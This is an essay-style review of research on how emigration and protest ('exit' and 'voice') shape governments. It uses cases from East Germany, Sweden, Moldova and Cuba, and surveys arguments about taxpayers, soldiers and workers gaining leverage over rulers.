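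The people who stayed had used voice to bring down the East German government, and the threat of exit then helped decide what replaced it. Much of the organized opposition hoped to reform socialism, but most of the public wanted what West Germans had. About 2,000 people a day were still moving west in January 1990. Marchers now chanted that if the West German mark came to them they would stay, and if it didn't they would go to it. The West German government, which had to house the newcomers, offered a currency union in February. East Germans voted for quick unification in March, and their state ceased to exist in October.

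### Why leaving set off protest

For forty years East Germany had fitted Hirschman's original idea that exit weakens voice, and his 1993 essay tried to explain why 1989 was different. Earlier, East Germans who got exit visas had left quietly. When tens of thousands left at once and West German television showed it, people could see that the state was unable to stop them. Hirschman called this a sign of a "serious, and general decline in state authority". A government that could no longer guard its border might also be unable to crush demonstrations.

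The exodus also upset people who had never planned to leave the country. Their doctors, colleagues and grown children were leaving, and they began to ask what was wrong with it. Honecker's view that nobody should shed a tear for those who left made them angrier.

Gehlbach applied his model to the same events and found a puzzle. In the model, citizens organize only if the cost is below (1 − q_C − q_L)/2. If leaving is worth 0.3 to citizens (q_C) and the leaders would keep 0.2 without them (q_L), the limit is 0.25. If the opening in Hungary raises the value of leaving to 0.5, the limit drops to 0.15, and people should become less willing to organize.

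Gehlbach offered several possible explanations. Organizing may have become much safer because Mikhail Gorbachev had let Poland and Hungary reform without sending troops. The departures may also have begun to hurt the leaders, and if what the leaders could expect to keep after an exodus fell from 0.2 to 0, the limit would return to 0.25. The third explanation is Hirschman's, that people learned from the exodus how weak the government was or how many of their neighbors were unhappy. The model can't represent this, because everyone in it already knows everything. All three changes happened within a few months, so one country's history can't show how much each mattered.

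A 2003 study by Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim provides limited evidence by comparing emigration and protest across East German counties. According to Gehlbach's summary, protest was higher in counties with more departures, but only up to a point, beyond which more departures went with less protest. The first departures may alert people, while later ones take away the friends and colleagues they would have marched with. But local anger could have caused both the leaving and the marching. The comparison also can't capture the effect of the television pictures, which reached even counties that nobody had left.

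*Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) argues that mass exit gave protesters a focal point, an event that lets people act together without planning it. Pfaff suggests that a popular movement against a state as centralized and watchful as East Germany needs a trigger from outside the political system. Exit is only one possible trigger. In November 1989, Czechs and Slovaks brought down their own government without fleeing in large numbers, encouraged partly by what they had just seen in East Germany.

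In ordinary times, leaving and protesting may be largely unrelated. For *Exit, Voice, and Collective Action*, Opp interviewed 1,153 people in Leipzig and a rural part of Saxony three times between 2000 and 2003. The correlation between planning to move away and protesting was close to zero, ranging from −0.01 to 0.10. Single people and those looking at jobs elsewhere were more likely to plan a move, while people whose friends and family expected them to be politically active were more likely to protest. By then, however, Saxons could do either without fear, and only about 1 percent were definitely planning to move.

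### Sweden, Mexico and Moldova

East Germany is one case, and economists have looked for others in which chance decided who emigrated. More than a million people left Sweden between the mid-nineteenth century and the 1920s, mostly for the United States. Severe frosts in the 1860s ruined harvests and pushed people to leave. The frosts caused more emigration where a port was close by, and the first emigrants then drew friends and relatives after them for decades. Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz (2019) therefore compared places that had suffered similar frosts but lay at different distances from the ports.

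"Exit, Voice, and Political Change," a study of Swedish mass migration to the United States, found that emigration made the people who stayed more politically active. Places that had lost more people later had more members in unions and the Social Democratic Party, and more workers there joined the general strike of 1909. These places also spent more on welfare and were more likely to adopt an elected local council. One explanation is that a farmhand with a cousin in Minnesota risked less by joining a union, because he could emigrate if his employer dismissed him. Emigration also made labor scarcer, so employers had more reason to keep the workers they had.

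Per Pettersson-Lidbom, another Swedish economist, disputed these findings. He argued that the early records missed about half of the emigrants and that the study hadn't fully separated the effects of frost from other differences in local weather. When he corrected for either problem, the relationship between emigration and later politics disappeared. The study's design is clever, but these objections make its result less secure.

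It also conflicts with the evidence from Mexico, where peasants organized less when emigration was easy. Sellars explained her reasoning in *Emigration and Collective Action* (2019). Suppose a village has 100 adults and a petition for land will succeed only if 60 sign. If 30 are likely to leave for the United States, organizers need 60 of the other 70. A farmer who would never leave knows this too, so he won't risk angering the landowner by signing a petition that will probably fail. The prospect of emigration can therefore stop a movement before anyone leaves.

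Both results could be right. A union branch can do some good with twenty members, so it doesn't collapse when others leave. A Swedish employer might dismiss an organizer but was unlikely to have him killed. The Swedish study also followed the effects of emigration over half a century, long enough for those who remained to build new organizations.

In Moldova, emigration's effect on voting depended on where the emigrants went. Few Moldovans worked abroad until Russia's financial crisis of 1998 ruined the country's main export market. Hundreds of thousands then left, some for Russia and others for Italy and elsewhere in western Europe. Toman Barsbai, Hillel Rapoport and colleagues (2017) compared communities that had voted similarly before the crisis. Communities that sent more people to western Europe turned away from the governing Communist Party over the next decade, while those that sent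 people to Russia showed no such shift.

The economists concluded that emigrants in the West had passed on information and political attitudes to people at home. If emigration had only removed unhappy voters, Moldova's Communists should have gained regardless of where emigrants went. A small change in votes was enough to matter because the Communists won 60 of the 101 seats in parliament in April 2009, one short of the number needed to choose a president. Parliament failed to choose one, which led to a second election in July, when the Communists fell to 48 seats and lost power.

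### Cuba since 2021

Cuba's recent exodus has been faster than East Germany's was before the Berlin Wall. According to official figures, the population fell from 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to about 9.7 million at the end of 2024, mostly through emigration. The Cuban demographer Juan Carlos Albizu-Campos thinks the population is closer to 8 million. American officials recorded about 225,000 Cuban arrivals in the 2022 fiscal year, more than in the Mariel boatlift of 1980 and the rafter crisis of 1994 combined.

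In Cuba, protest came before the exodus. On July 11, 2021, people in dozens of towns marched against shortages, blackouts and the government, in the largest protests since the 1959 revolution. The police arrested more than a thousand people, and courts sentenced some to over 20 years in prison. That November, Nicaragua, whose government was friendly to Cuba's, stopped requiring visas from Cubans. This opened a land route to the United States, and many people who might have marched again left by flying to Managua.

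The departures from Cuba didn't set off protests like those in Leipzig in 1989, and Hirschman's explanation of the East German case suggests why. East Germans could see from the exodus that their government had lost control, because it had been trying to prevent people from leaving. Cuba had abolished its exit permit for most people in 2013 and had encouraged mass departures in earlier crises, so full flights to Managua were no sign that its government had lost control.

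Protests continued in Cuba. In March 2024 people in Santiago de Cuba demonstrated over food and power cuts, and the authorities sent extra food. In 2025 students objected when the state telephone company sharply raised the price of mobile data, and the company offered them a cheaper package but kept the increase for most other people. The government also legalized small private companies in 2021, shortly after the July protests, though it had already been planning to. None of this loosened the Communist Party's hold on politics, and the party was still in power at the end of 2025.

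Emigration may have helped the Cuban government survive, but so did long prison sentences, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the exodus. The United States closed its main legal routes for Cubans in January 2025, and a year later it captured the president of Venezuela, whose government had been supplying Cuba with oil. Cuba is now a harder case to learn from, because whatever happens to its government after these events will have causes other than emigration.

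### Why rulers open or close the border

About four fifths of autocracies let some people leave and stop others, using exit visas, no-travel lists or control over passports.

Michael Miller and Margaret Peters (2020) studied what determines how much autocracies restrict emigration. Because a country's policy affects how many people actually leave, they used geography and economic conditions to predict how many would want to leave and where they would go. Autocracies whose emigrants would mostly go to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their rulers restricted emigration more. Autocracies whose emigrants would leave mainly for economic reasons tended to last longer and restrict emigration less. Rulers seem to understand fairly well which kind of emigration threatens them.

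Governments also try to keep people who are expensive to replace. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants, many of them Jewish, a fee for their schooling that could equal several years' salary. The United States responded with a law that tied trade benefits to freer emigration. Cuba opened its border in 2013 but told medical specialists in 2015 that they would again need permission to travel. It earns a good deal of its foreign income by sending doctors to work abroad under government contracts, so it loses far more when a surgeon moves to Miami than when an unemployed critic does.

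### Which departures matter

How emigration affects the people who stay depends partly on who leaves. A movement that loses its organizers, as in East Germany in 1984, has to start again. If ordinary workers leave, as in Sweden, those who remain become harder to replace and may gain leverage over employers and the state.

Whether emigration leads to reform also depends on what emigrants send back. Catia Batista and Pedro Vicente ran an experiment in Cape Verde, which has a very large diaspora, to see who would demand better government. They gave people prepaid postcards and told them that if enough came back, the national media would publish the results of a survey on corruption. People in places with more emigrants were more likely to mail the cards, especially if the emigrants lived in the United States. Visitors can have a similar effect. Some East German districts near the border had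 an arrangement that made visits from West Germany easier, and in 1989 they had an estimated 25 percent more days of protest than nearby districts without it.

Researchers disagree about whether remittances, the money emigrants send home, help or weaken autocratic governments. Faisal Ahmed found in 2012 that remittances help these governments survive. He argued that when families can pay for their own food and medicine, a government can spend less on them and more on its supporters. Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright found in 2015 that remittances make democracy more likely in countries ruled by a dominant party. Such parties often win votes by handing out jobs and food, and families who receive remittances don't need these handouts. Remittances may well have both effects, depending on how a ruler stays in power.

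None of this will produce reform unless the ruler has a reason to care. Irish politicians needed votes and Moldova's Communists had to win an election, so discontent over emigration or ideas from abroad could cost them their jobs. Eritrea has had no national election since independence in 1993, and the same president has ruled throughout. Hundreds of thousands of people have fled, many of them to escape national service that can last for decades. The government needs their labor, so it rarely lets people of service age leave legally. It asks Eritreans abroad for 2 percent of their income, and those who refuse may be unable to get a passport or other papers from the embassy.

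## Is leaving or speaking the better way to find mistakes?

Eritrea's rulers hardly need to be told why young people flee, but officials also make mistakes they don't know about, such as choosing a reading program that leaves many children behind. Some scholars think people find such mistakes better when they can leave, because they judge carefully when they choose for themselves. Others think people have to speak up, because officials can't tell from departures what went wrong.

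### Why movers may judge better than voters

In *Introduction, Free to Move* (2020), the legal scholar Ilya Somin named two weaknesses of elections: a single voter has almost no chance of changing the result, and therefore has little reason to study the issues. Someone who moves to another town, by contrast, nearly always gets the town they chose. In *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* (2014), Somin put the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election at about 1 in 60 million.

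Suppose a week of research would raise someone's chance of picking the better of two options from 60 to 70 percent, and the better option is worth $10,000 more to them. The research is worth $1,000 if they are choosing a town to live in, but less than two thousandths of a cent if they are voting for president, because one vote is very unlikely to decide the election.

Most voters care about other people too, which raises the value of a vote to them. In *Looking But Not Seeing*, a critical review of Somin's 2013 book on political ignorance, Gunn recounts a formula in which voters care a thousandth as much about each fellow citizen as about themselves. If 300 million citizens would each gain $10,000 from the better president, a vote is worth about $50 to such a person, and a week of research is worth about $5. That could explain why people bother to vote but not to study.

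Just after the 2010 congressional elections, only 42 percent of Americans knew that the Republicans had won the House but not the Senate. Somin contrasts this with the roughly one million black Americans who left the South between 1880 and 1920. Most had very little schooling, and southern governments often tried to keep them ignorant, yet they found out that conditions were better elsewhere. The comparison somewhat overstates how well people inform themselves when they can move, because those who never heard about the North stayed in the South and aren't among the million.

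Movers also need to know less. They can see that one town is better than another without knowing whether its government deserves the credit, and a worker who has tried two employers only has to know which job was better. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman builds a theory on this point in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019). As Moore (2021) summarizes the argument in *Architects and Engineers*, anyone who wants to solve a social problem through policy has to know whether the problem is serious, what causes it, what would relieve it and what downsides the remedy would have. That requires predicting how huge numbers of strangers will behave.

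In passages quoted by Econlib, Friedman thinks competition helps because several people can try different ideas at once, all of which may be wrong, and customers and workers can compare the results. He doesn't claim that business owners are wiser than officials. He called a state designed around such competition an "exitocracy". It would also redistribute a lot of income, since poor people often can't afford to leave a bad situation.

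Pennington (2011) adds in *Robust Political Economy* that spreading decisions among many people limits the damage from each mistake. If a national ministry picks a bad way to teach reading, the mistake harms children in every town. If ten towns choose separately, perhaps two pick the bad method, and the other eight show that another method works better. But a good national choice would also reach every child at once, so the argument depends on how often the ministry is wrong and how quickly it would notice.

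Friedman's argument works best for things that people try often and whose effects they can feel. Someone who dislikes a restaurant can eat elsewhere next week. The argument works less well for learning to read, which a child does only once, or for lead in drinking water, which nobody can taste. Gunn objects that a strong incentive doesn't help people who don't realize what they don't know. A family with every reason to choose a safe town won't check the lead levels if it has never heard of the danger.

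Officials also have to work out why people left. If people can move to a better town without knowing what makes it better, officials can't find out by counting the movers. Gunn mentions people who left high-tax Massachusetts for low-tax New Hampshire and apparently kept their political views, making New Hampshire more liberal. If low taxes attracted them, they don't seem to have concluded that Massachusetts was badly governed.

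### What people learn by speaking

Hirschman wrote that an organization learns of its customers' departures through "a set of statistics". Those statistics don't explain why the customers left, but people who speak up can say what is wrong, even when they have nowhere else to go.

American AIDS patients in the 1980s couldn't switch to another drug regulator. Activists from ACT UP and other groups learned the science and challenged how federal agencies tested drugs. They knew things the researchers had missed. According to the sociologist Steven Epstein's history of the movement, some patients in drug trials pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the real drug, which spoiled the comparison with a placebo. *Defending The Priority of Democracy* (Knight and Johnson, 2013) describes how the activists persuaded the agencies to change their testing and approval rules. The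 patients drew on personal experience, the kind of knowledge Friedman trusted most, but they used it to complain.

The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson argue that people will always disagree about which matters to leave to markets, to experts or to elected governments. They think democracy is the best way to make that choice and to keep reviewing it. Every vote produces losers, who have a reason to watch how the winners' plan turns out and a right to reopen the question, so this can work even if voters aren't especially wise. In a passage quoted in *Pragmatist theory of democracy* (2012), they say democracy is also better than its rivals at monitoring its own performance.

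Moore uses flooding to show why people can't settle such questions only by leaving. A homeowner can build a wall around a house, but the water runs onto the neighbors' land. The Dutch treat flood protection as a shared responsibility, while some buildings in Miami have private sea walls. Somebody has to decide which approach a city will take before its residents can choose among wall builders. Benson (2020) likewise argues in *Exit, Voice and Technocracy* that a government needs expert knowledge to create good opportunities for exit. This is a serious problem for Friedman, who doubted that governments could have such knowledge. People may still choose well, however, once the rules are in place.

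Democracy has a similar difficulty. Somin points out that people can't vote until somebody has decided who may vote and how. In *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy* (Crooked Timber, 2013), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule adds that voters who may choose any institutions they like might choose to suspend democracy. Knight and Johnson reply that the losers would object and press for the decision to be reversed, but this answers the worry only if the new government lets them do so.

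### A polluted river

Suppose a river flows past four towns. A tannery in the town farthest upstream saves $2 million a year by dumping its waste in the water, which does $1 million of harm a year in each of the three towns downstream. The total harm is $1 million a year more than the saving, so the four towns together would be better off if the dumping stopped.

People in the lower towns can leave, but then their own mayors lose residents, not the mayor of the top town, whose tanneries cause the pollution. The top town has clean water and tannery jobs, so it may even attract some of the people who leave. Homeowners who leave still lose money, because the pollution lowers the price of their homes. Somin concedes that foot voting can't protect land, and that governments sometimes attract mobile firms at the expense of landowners.

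Exit and comparison work better for mistakes within one town. If the three lower towns filter their drinking water in different ways, residents can see which filter works best, and the other towns can copy it. They would then cope with the pollution more cheaply, but the tannery would go on dumping.

Governments seem to care less about pollution that flows to their neighbors. Molly Lipscomb and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak (2017) found that rivers in Brazil, where county borders have often changed, got dirtier as they neared the point where they left a county. In the United States, Hilary Sigman (2005) estimated that water quality was about 4 percent worse downstream of states that ran their own clean water programs.

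An angler who speaks up can report that fish die whenever the tannery empties its tanks at night. The three towns can also ask the state government to ban the dumping. They may still lose if the top town has more voters or the tannery's owner has friends in the legislature. Most voters elsewhere in the state will also know little about the river.

The tannery's shareholders could also stop the dumping. Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compared investors who sell their shares in a harmful company with investors who stay and vote. A shareholder who owns a thousandth of the tannery would lose $2,000 if the dumping ended, while everyone else would gain about $1 million in total, after subtracting the other shareholders' losses. If she values a dollar for other people at one cent, that gain is worth about $10,000 to her, so she votes to end the dumping. If she sells instead, a buyer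 who doesn't care about the river can take her place.

The economists concluded that voting leads to the best result for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while exit does so only if all investors care a good deal about society. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voting, though neither generally gives the best result. Somin worries that people with little at stake won't study the question, but such people also give up little by voting for what helps others.

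### Who can afford to leave?

Political theorists have often treated exit as something for markets. Warren (2011) argued in *Voting with Your Feet* that it can also give power to people nobody listens to. Everyone can speak at a small town meeting, but in a large city people need time, education and organization to be heard. According to Schoppa, Warren thought that people without these resources mostly stay silent, so making exit harder wouldn't give them a voice.

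Martin, in *Spillovers from Voice and Exit*, adds that people compete to be heard, so one person's influence reduces another's. He thinks the ability to leave, however, becomes more valuable when others have it too. That seems right for customers, since a new school or clinic needs enough people who are free to switch to it. But in the Mexican villages that Sellars studied, the prospect of neighbors leaving made it harder for those who stayed to organize.

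Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) defended exit on republican grounds. Republicans in political philosophy hold that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will. A servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel tomorrow. Republicans have usually relied on laws and active citizens to protect people from this power, but Taylor argued that the ability to leave a spouse, an employer or a government can protect them too. A worker who can get an equally good job tomorrow has little to fear from a bad-tempered boss. Taylor wanted the state to help pay for leaving, and according to Schoppa he would give poorer residents money and information so that they could choose between local governments. However, being able to leave doesn't protect a worker from practices that every employer has adopted.

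Leaving is harder still when it means giving up family and faith. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that the state should let religious and cultural groups live by their own rules, even harsh ones, as long as members are free to leave. He accepted that members could lose a great deal by leaving but denied that this made them unfree.

Susan Moller Okin had criticized an earlier version of this view in 2002. She pointed out that in many groups girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn that they shouldn't make their own decisions. The women with the most reason to leave may therefore be the least able to. They also have less influence if they stay, because nobody believes they will go. And many don't want to lose everyone they love to escape one unfair rule.

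Courts have sided with religious communities that can be hard to leave. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against former members of a Hutterite colony in Manitoba who had been expelled for joining another church. All property belonged to the community, so they left with no share of what they had worked for. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. Around 85 percent or more of Amish children later join the church. They may stay because they are happy, or because they see little chance of a good life elsewhere with eight years of schooling and no family to help them.

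Kukathas was more afraid of a state that could decide which groups treat their members acceptably. Australian governments took many Aboriginal children from their families well into the 1960s, often claiming it was for the children's own good. But Okin was surely right that permission to leave is of little use to a woman with no money, no schooling and nowhere to sleep. The state could offer housing and training to people who leave without judging a group's beliefs. Requiring more schooling beforehand is harder to reconcile with Kukathas's view, since the Amish parents had objected to exactly that.

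### Informing people in charge and making them act

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots about such errors. NASA can't punish an airline that ignores the reports, but airlines and regulators want to prevent crashes, so information is often enough to get them to act.

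When the people in charge don't want to fix a mistake, they also have to expect to be worse off if they leave it alone. This pressure can work even when nobody tells them anything new. In 2001 Florida announced scholarships that would help poorer pupils attend private schools. David Figlio and Cassandra Hart (2014) found that test scores then rose more in public schools with more private schools nearby. The gains were small, but they came before any pupil had used a scholarship to leave, so the schools can't have learned anything from those departures.

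Somin used studies of this kind to answer Hirschman's fear that school choice would weaken voice. In a reply to Thierer's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation*, he also asked why parents who could force a school to improve would leave instead. The model of Clark and colleagues suggests that these parents may gain more by leaving than by getting the school to improve.

Information about a problem often achieves little without pressure to fix it. From the 1930s the Dutch complained about salt that French potash mines were dumping into the Rhine. The source was known, but the Netherlands couldn't move away from the mouth of the river and had little leverage over France. An agreement signed in 1976 had the Dutch pay 34 percent of the cost of reducing the dumping and France 30 percent, but opposition in France kept it from taking effect until 1985.

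Frey and Schneider (2020) see the same weakness in online communities, where users can say almost anything but rarely control the rules. They call such speech "affective voice", as opposed to "effective voice", which leads to a binding decision. A strike with a list of demands can give the employer both information and pressure, because the employer learns what the workers want and loses money until they return.

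In 1989, East Germany's leaders had information about why people were leaving. A secret police report completed on September 9 listed shortages, poor services, travel restrictions and officials who brushed off complaints. The party kept Honecker in charge for another five weeks, until the crowds in Leipzig had grown too large to ignore.

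## Why have rulers needed their people?

The East German government gave way in October 1989 after its police did not shoot the marchers in Leipzig. Every ruler depends on some people to carry out orders, and most have also needed far more people to pay taxes, fight wars and work. Ordinary people have sometimes gained rights and influence because rulers needed them, but the same need has sometimes led rulers to stop them from leaving.

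### Taxpayers

A ruler can send soldiers to collect taxes, but soldiers are expensive and people hide what they own. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that collecting taxes costs less when most people pay without being forced. She called this quasi-voluntary compliance, because people choose to pay but know that the ruler could punish them if they didn't. They go on paying as long as they think the ruler is keeping his promises and their neighbors are paying too. This gives the ruler a reason to keep his promises, and he may even accept a parliament that can check whether he does.

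Bates and Lien (1985) argued in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that a government in need of revenue will defer most to people whose assets can move. Suppose a king taxes landowners who earn £2,000 a year and wool merchants who earn £1,000, both at 10 percent. The landowners want a war with Flanders, where the merchants sell their wool. If the king goes to war, half the merchants' business will move abroad, and he will lose £50 a year. If he makes peace, the landowners will object, but they can't move their fields, so he will still collect £200 from them. He will therefore make peace unless the war is worth more than £50 a year to him.

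The merchants get the policy they prefer with only half the landowners' income. Bates and Lien thought this helped explain the origins of democracy and its limits, since a government that bargains for revenue has little reason to listen to people who can't keep their wealth from being taxed.

Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) applied a similar idea to a thousand years of European wars. Rulers everywhere needed money to fight, but what they gave in return depended on who had the money. In the Italian city-states, merchants held much of the wealth and came to run the governments. Russia had few rich merchants, so the tsars gave nobles land and power over the peasants in exchange for service. England fell in between. In 1689 Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary on terms that kept taxation under its control, then approved much higher taxes than earlier kings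 had managed to collect.

The English Parliament may have begun differently, though. In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, Boucoyannis (2015) argues that it arose in the thirteenth century because the crown was strong. English kings could order nobles to attend, and a noble who stayed away from the king's court looked like a rebel. Towns and counties had to send representatives with full power to commit them to whatever the king and nobles decided. They also had to pay these representatives, and a knight's pay could be twice his daily wage in war. In France, local groups were independent enough to bargain hard over taxes. They mostly used that independence to resist the king's demands, and no national parliament took hold.

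Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining mattered once a parliament existed. She thinks the English one lasted because the crown taxed the nobles too. Only they were strong enough to stand up to a king, and paying taxes gave them a reason to defend the institution that set those taxes. On her account, a king's need for money led to a lasting parliament only where he could already tax powerful people.

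Jonathan Weigel (2020) used an experiment to test whether taxation still makes people speak up in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where most residents had never paid a formal tax. The provincial government chose at random which of 356 neighborhoods its property tax collectors would visit. In the taxed neighborhoods, the share of owners who paid rose from almost zero to about 12 percent. Residents there also became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or hand in a written assessment of the government, although taking part cost them roughly a day's household income. The experiment is good evidence that taxation leads people to use their voice, but it doesn't show that the government listened.

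### Soldiers

An anonymous Athenian of the fifth century BC, who despised democracy, conceded that the city's poor had a fair claim to power because they rowed its warships. Modern mass armies gave millions of men a similar claim. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners there demanded "one man, one gun, one vote". Parliament extended the vote to nearly all men within the decade. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, when about four men in ten couldn't vote. In 1918 it gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and most women over 30.

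Mass armies may also have led to higher taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argued that when a government conscripts ordinary men, people demand a comparable sacrifice from the wealthy. Top income tax rates had never exceeded 10 percent before 1914 (Stanford News, *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*). The First World War pushed the top rate in advanced economies that mobilized from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent (New Rambler Review, *Taxation as Compensation*). Countries that stayed out of the war raised theirs much less.

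The two later extended this work to 20 democracies since 1800 and, according to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, found little evidence that democratization itself had led to high taxes on the rich. If that is right, poor men gained more on taxation from being needed as soldiers than from getting the vote.

Not every country that fought a mass war taxed the rich so heavily. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds that taxes on the rich rose much less where war had destroyed much of a country's capital, because people worried about how to pay for rebuilding. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, argues that comparing tax rates between countries can't show how war raised them. Conscripts may have demanded higher taxes on the rich, but a government at war also needs a lot of money quickly, and the rich have more to tax.

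Military service has often won people no rights. The Soviet Union put more than 30 million people in uniform during the Second World War and gave them no more say in government afterward. France recruited well over 100,000 West Africans in the First World War, and most remained colonial subjects without political rights until 1946. The African residents of four towns in Senegal fared better because they alone in the region could already elect a deputy to the French parliament. Their deputy, Blaise Diagne, bargained for them by offering to help with recruitment, and in 1916 he secured a law confirming that they were French citizens.

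Scheve doubts that tax rates will return to their postwar heights. He told Stanford FSI, in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, that he expects drones and professional soldiers to fight future wars, which would weaken the old argument about shared sacrifice.

### Workers who can stop the economy

British coal miners went on strike for higher pay in 1972 and 1974 and won both times, because the country's power stations were running short of coal. When they struck again in 1984, over pit closures, Margaret Thatcher's government had built up large stocks of coal, and power stations burned more oil. Many miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working. The strike lasted a year, far longer than the earlier two, but the strikers won no concessions.

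The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal helped workers win the vote and the welfare state, because a fairly small number of miners and railwaymen could cut off a country's energy. Oil moves by pipeline and tanker and needs fewer workers.

Workers' movements seem to have an unusually good record against dictators. For *Who Revolts* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig recorded which social group dominated each major opposition movement worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than any other kind, even after the researchers accounted for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. In their summary of the study, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), they report that peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. They suggest that peasants may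 have lacked either the power to change the regime or the desire for democracy.

They also contrast two of the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011. In Tunisia, organized labor was part of the broad coalition that helped the country become a democracy. Egypt's movement drew mainly on urban professionals, and the country soon returned to autocracy. Tunisia's democracy lasted about ten years, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021.

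*Striking it Free* (Butcher, Gray and Mitchell, 2017) found that campaigns of civil resistance were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail, and more likely to lead to democracy when national trade unions joined them. Large campaigns were also more likely to succeed in the short term, but size made no clear difference to whether they failed or whether democracy followed. The paper attributes the difference unions made to their links to workers on whom the state partly depends. But unions may also prefer to join campaigns that look likely to win.

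### Soldiers and police who hold back

A ruler who can do without the protesters still needs people to stop them. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, an influential 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to change a regime, end an occupation or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Nonviolent campaigns were reportedly 46 times more likely to succeed if large parts of the security forces stopped obeying orders.

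That figure is a ratio of odds, so the difference in probability is smaller than it sounds. If a campaign had a 20 percent chance of success without defections, it would have about a 92 percent chance with them. The estimate comes from only 94 nonviolent campaigns. Soldiers may also defect because they see that the government is already losing, and Stephan and Chenoweth said that their data couldn't establish cause and effect. They also acknowledged that the data left out campaigns that were crushed early, which makes nonviolence look more successful. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large-scale defections.

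Researchers still disagree about how much better nonviolence works than violence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalyzed the results in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They found that the book misreported some results in ways that favored its argument, and that modest changes to the statistical models could remove the advantage of nonviolence. They don't claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan posted corrected tables in April 2026. In August they released a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, and called the evidence "surprisingly strong" in its title.

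Soldiers can withhold their help from a ruler without changing sides, and shirking alone may be enough for unarmed protesters. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticize the regime or withdraw their support from it. Desertion and switching sides were more common in violent campaigns.

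Mass protest may also have worked well only for a few decades. In *Only a Moment in Time*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) studied campaigns for democracy between 1900 and 2019 that drew at least 1,000 people. Campaigns made a transition to democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s but had no detectable effect before or after. About ten of the failed campaigns after 2010 would have to have succeeded to substantially weaken the finding of a recent decline. For most of the twentieth century, protest did make rulers more likely to lose office, but that effect also disappeared around 2010. People still protest often, and they found that neither the movements' characteristics nor the use of repression explained the change. Dahl and colleagues suspect that the incentives of rulers and elites and the international environment mattered more.

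Rulers can make defection less likely by hiring guards who have little in common with potential protesters. In Bahrain in 2011, mostly Shia protesters faced police and soldiers who were overwhelmingly Sunni, many of them recruits from abroad. The security forces stayed loyal, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to support the government.

People whom a ruler doesn't need can sometimes win over the people he depends on. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975. By 1980 it had destroyed most of the armed resistance, and nearly a third of the Timorese had died. In 1991 Indonesian troops shot more than 200 people at a funeral procession, and a British filmmaker recorded it. Stephan and Chenoweth describe how Timorese activists then tried to persuade Indonesians that both peoples had a common enemy in the dictator, Suharto. The activists learned Indonesian, studied at Indonesian universities and held joint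 protests with Indonesians.

Suharto fell in 1998 after protests by Indonesians. His successor was under heavy foreign pressure and saw East Timor as a strain on the economy, so he allowed a referendum there. Almost 80 percent of voters chose independence. Indonesian-backed militias then destroyed much of the territory before an international force arrived.

### When scarce workers lose their freedom

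The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, so landlords needed the surviving workers much more. In England they tried to keep wages down with a law of 1351 that set wages at their level from before the plague and punished workers who left before their contracts ended. But landlords who were short of workers secretly outbid each other, and serfs ran away to manors and towns where nobody asked where they came from. A century later laborers could buy about twice as much with their wages as before the plague, and by 1500 serfdom had nearly disappeared from England.

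Serfdom became stricter in eastern Europe. A Polish law of 1496 let only one peasant a year leave each village. In 1497 Russia limited peasants' moves to two weeks in late autumn, and in 1649 it banned them. These laws came long after the plague, which may also have killed fewer people in the east, so the plague alone can't explain them. But labor was scarce in both eastern and western Europe, and peasants became freer only in the west.

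The economist Evsey Domar offered an explanation for the eastern case in 1970. He argued that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three. Suppose a peasant can grow ten sacks of grain a year on empty land. He won't work for a landlord for less than ten sacks, but he would grow only ten on the landlord's land, so the landlord would get nothing. To live off the land, the landlord has to stop the peasants from leaving. In the sixteenth century Russia conquered large areas of thinly settled land, and peasants began moving there from the estates that supported the tsar's cavalry. The tsars needed the cavalry, so they bound the peasants to the estates.

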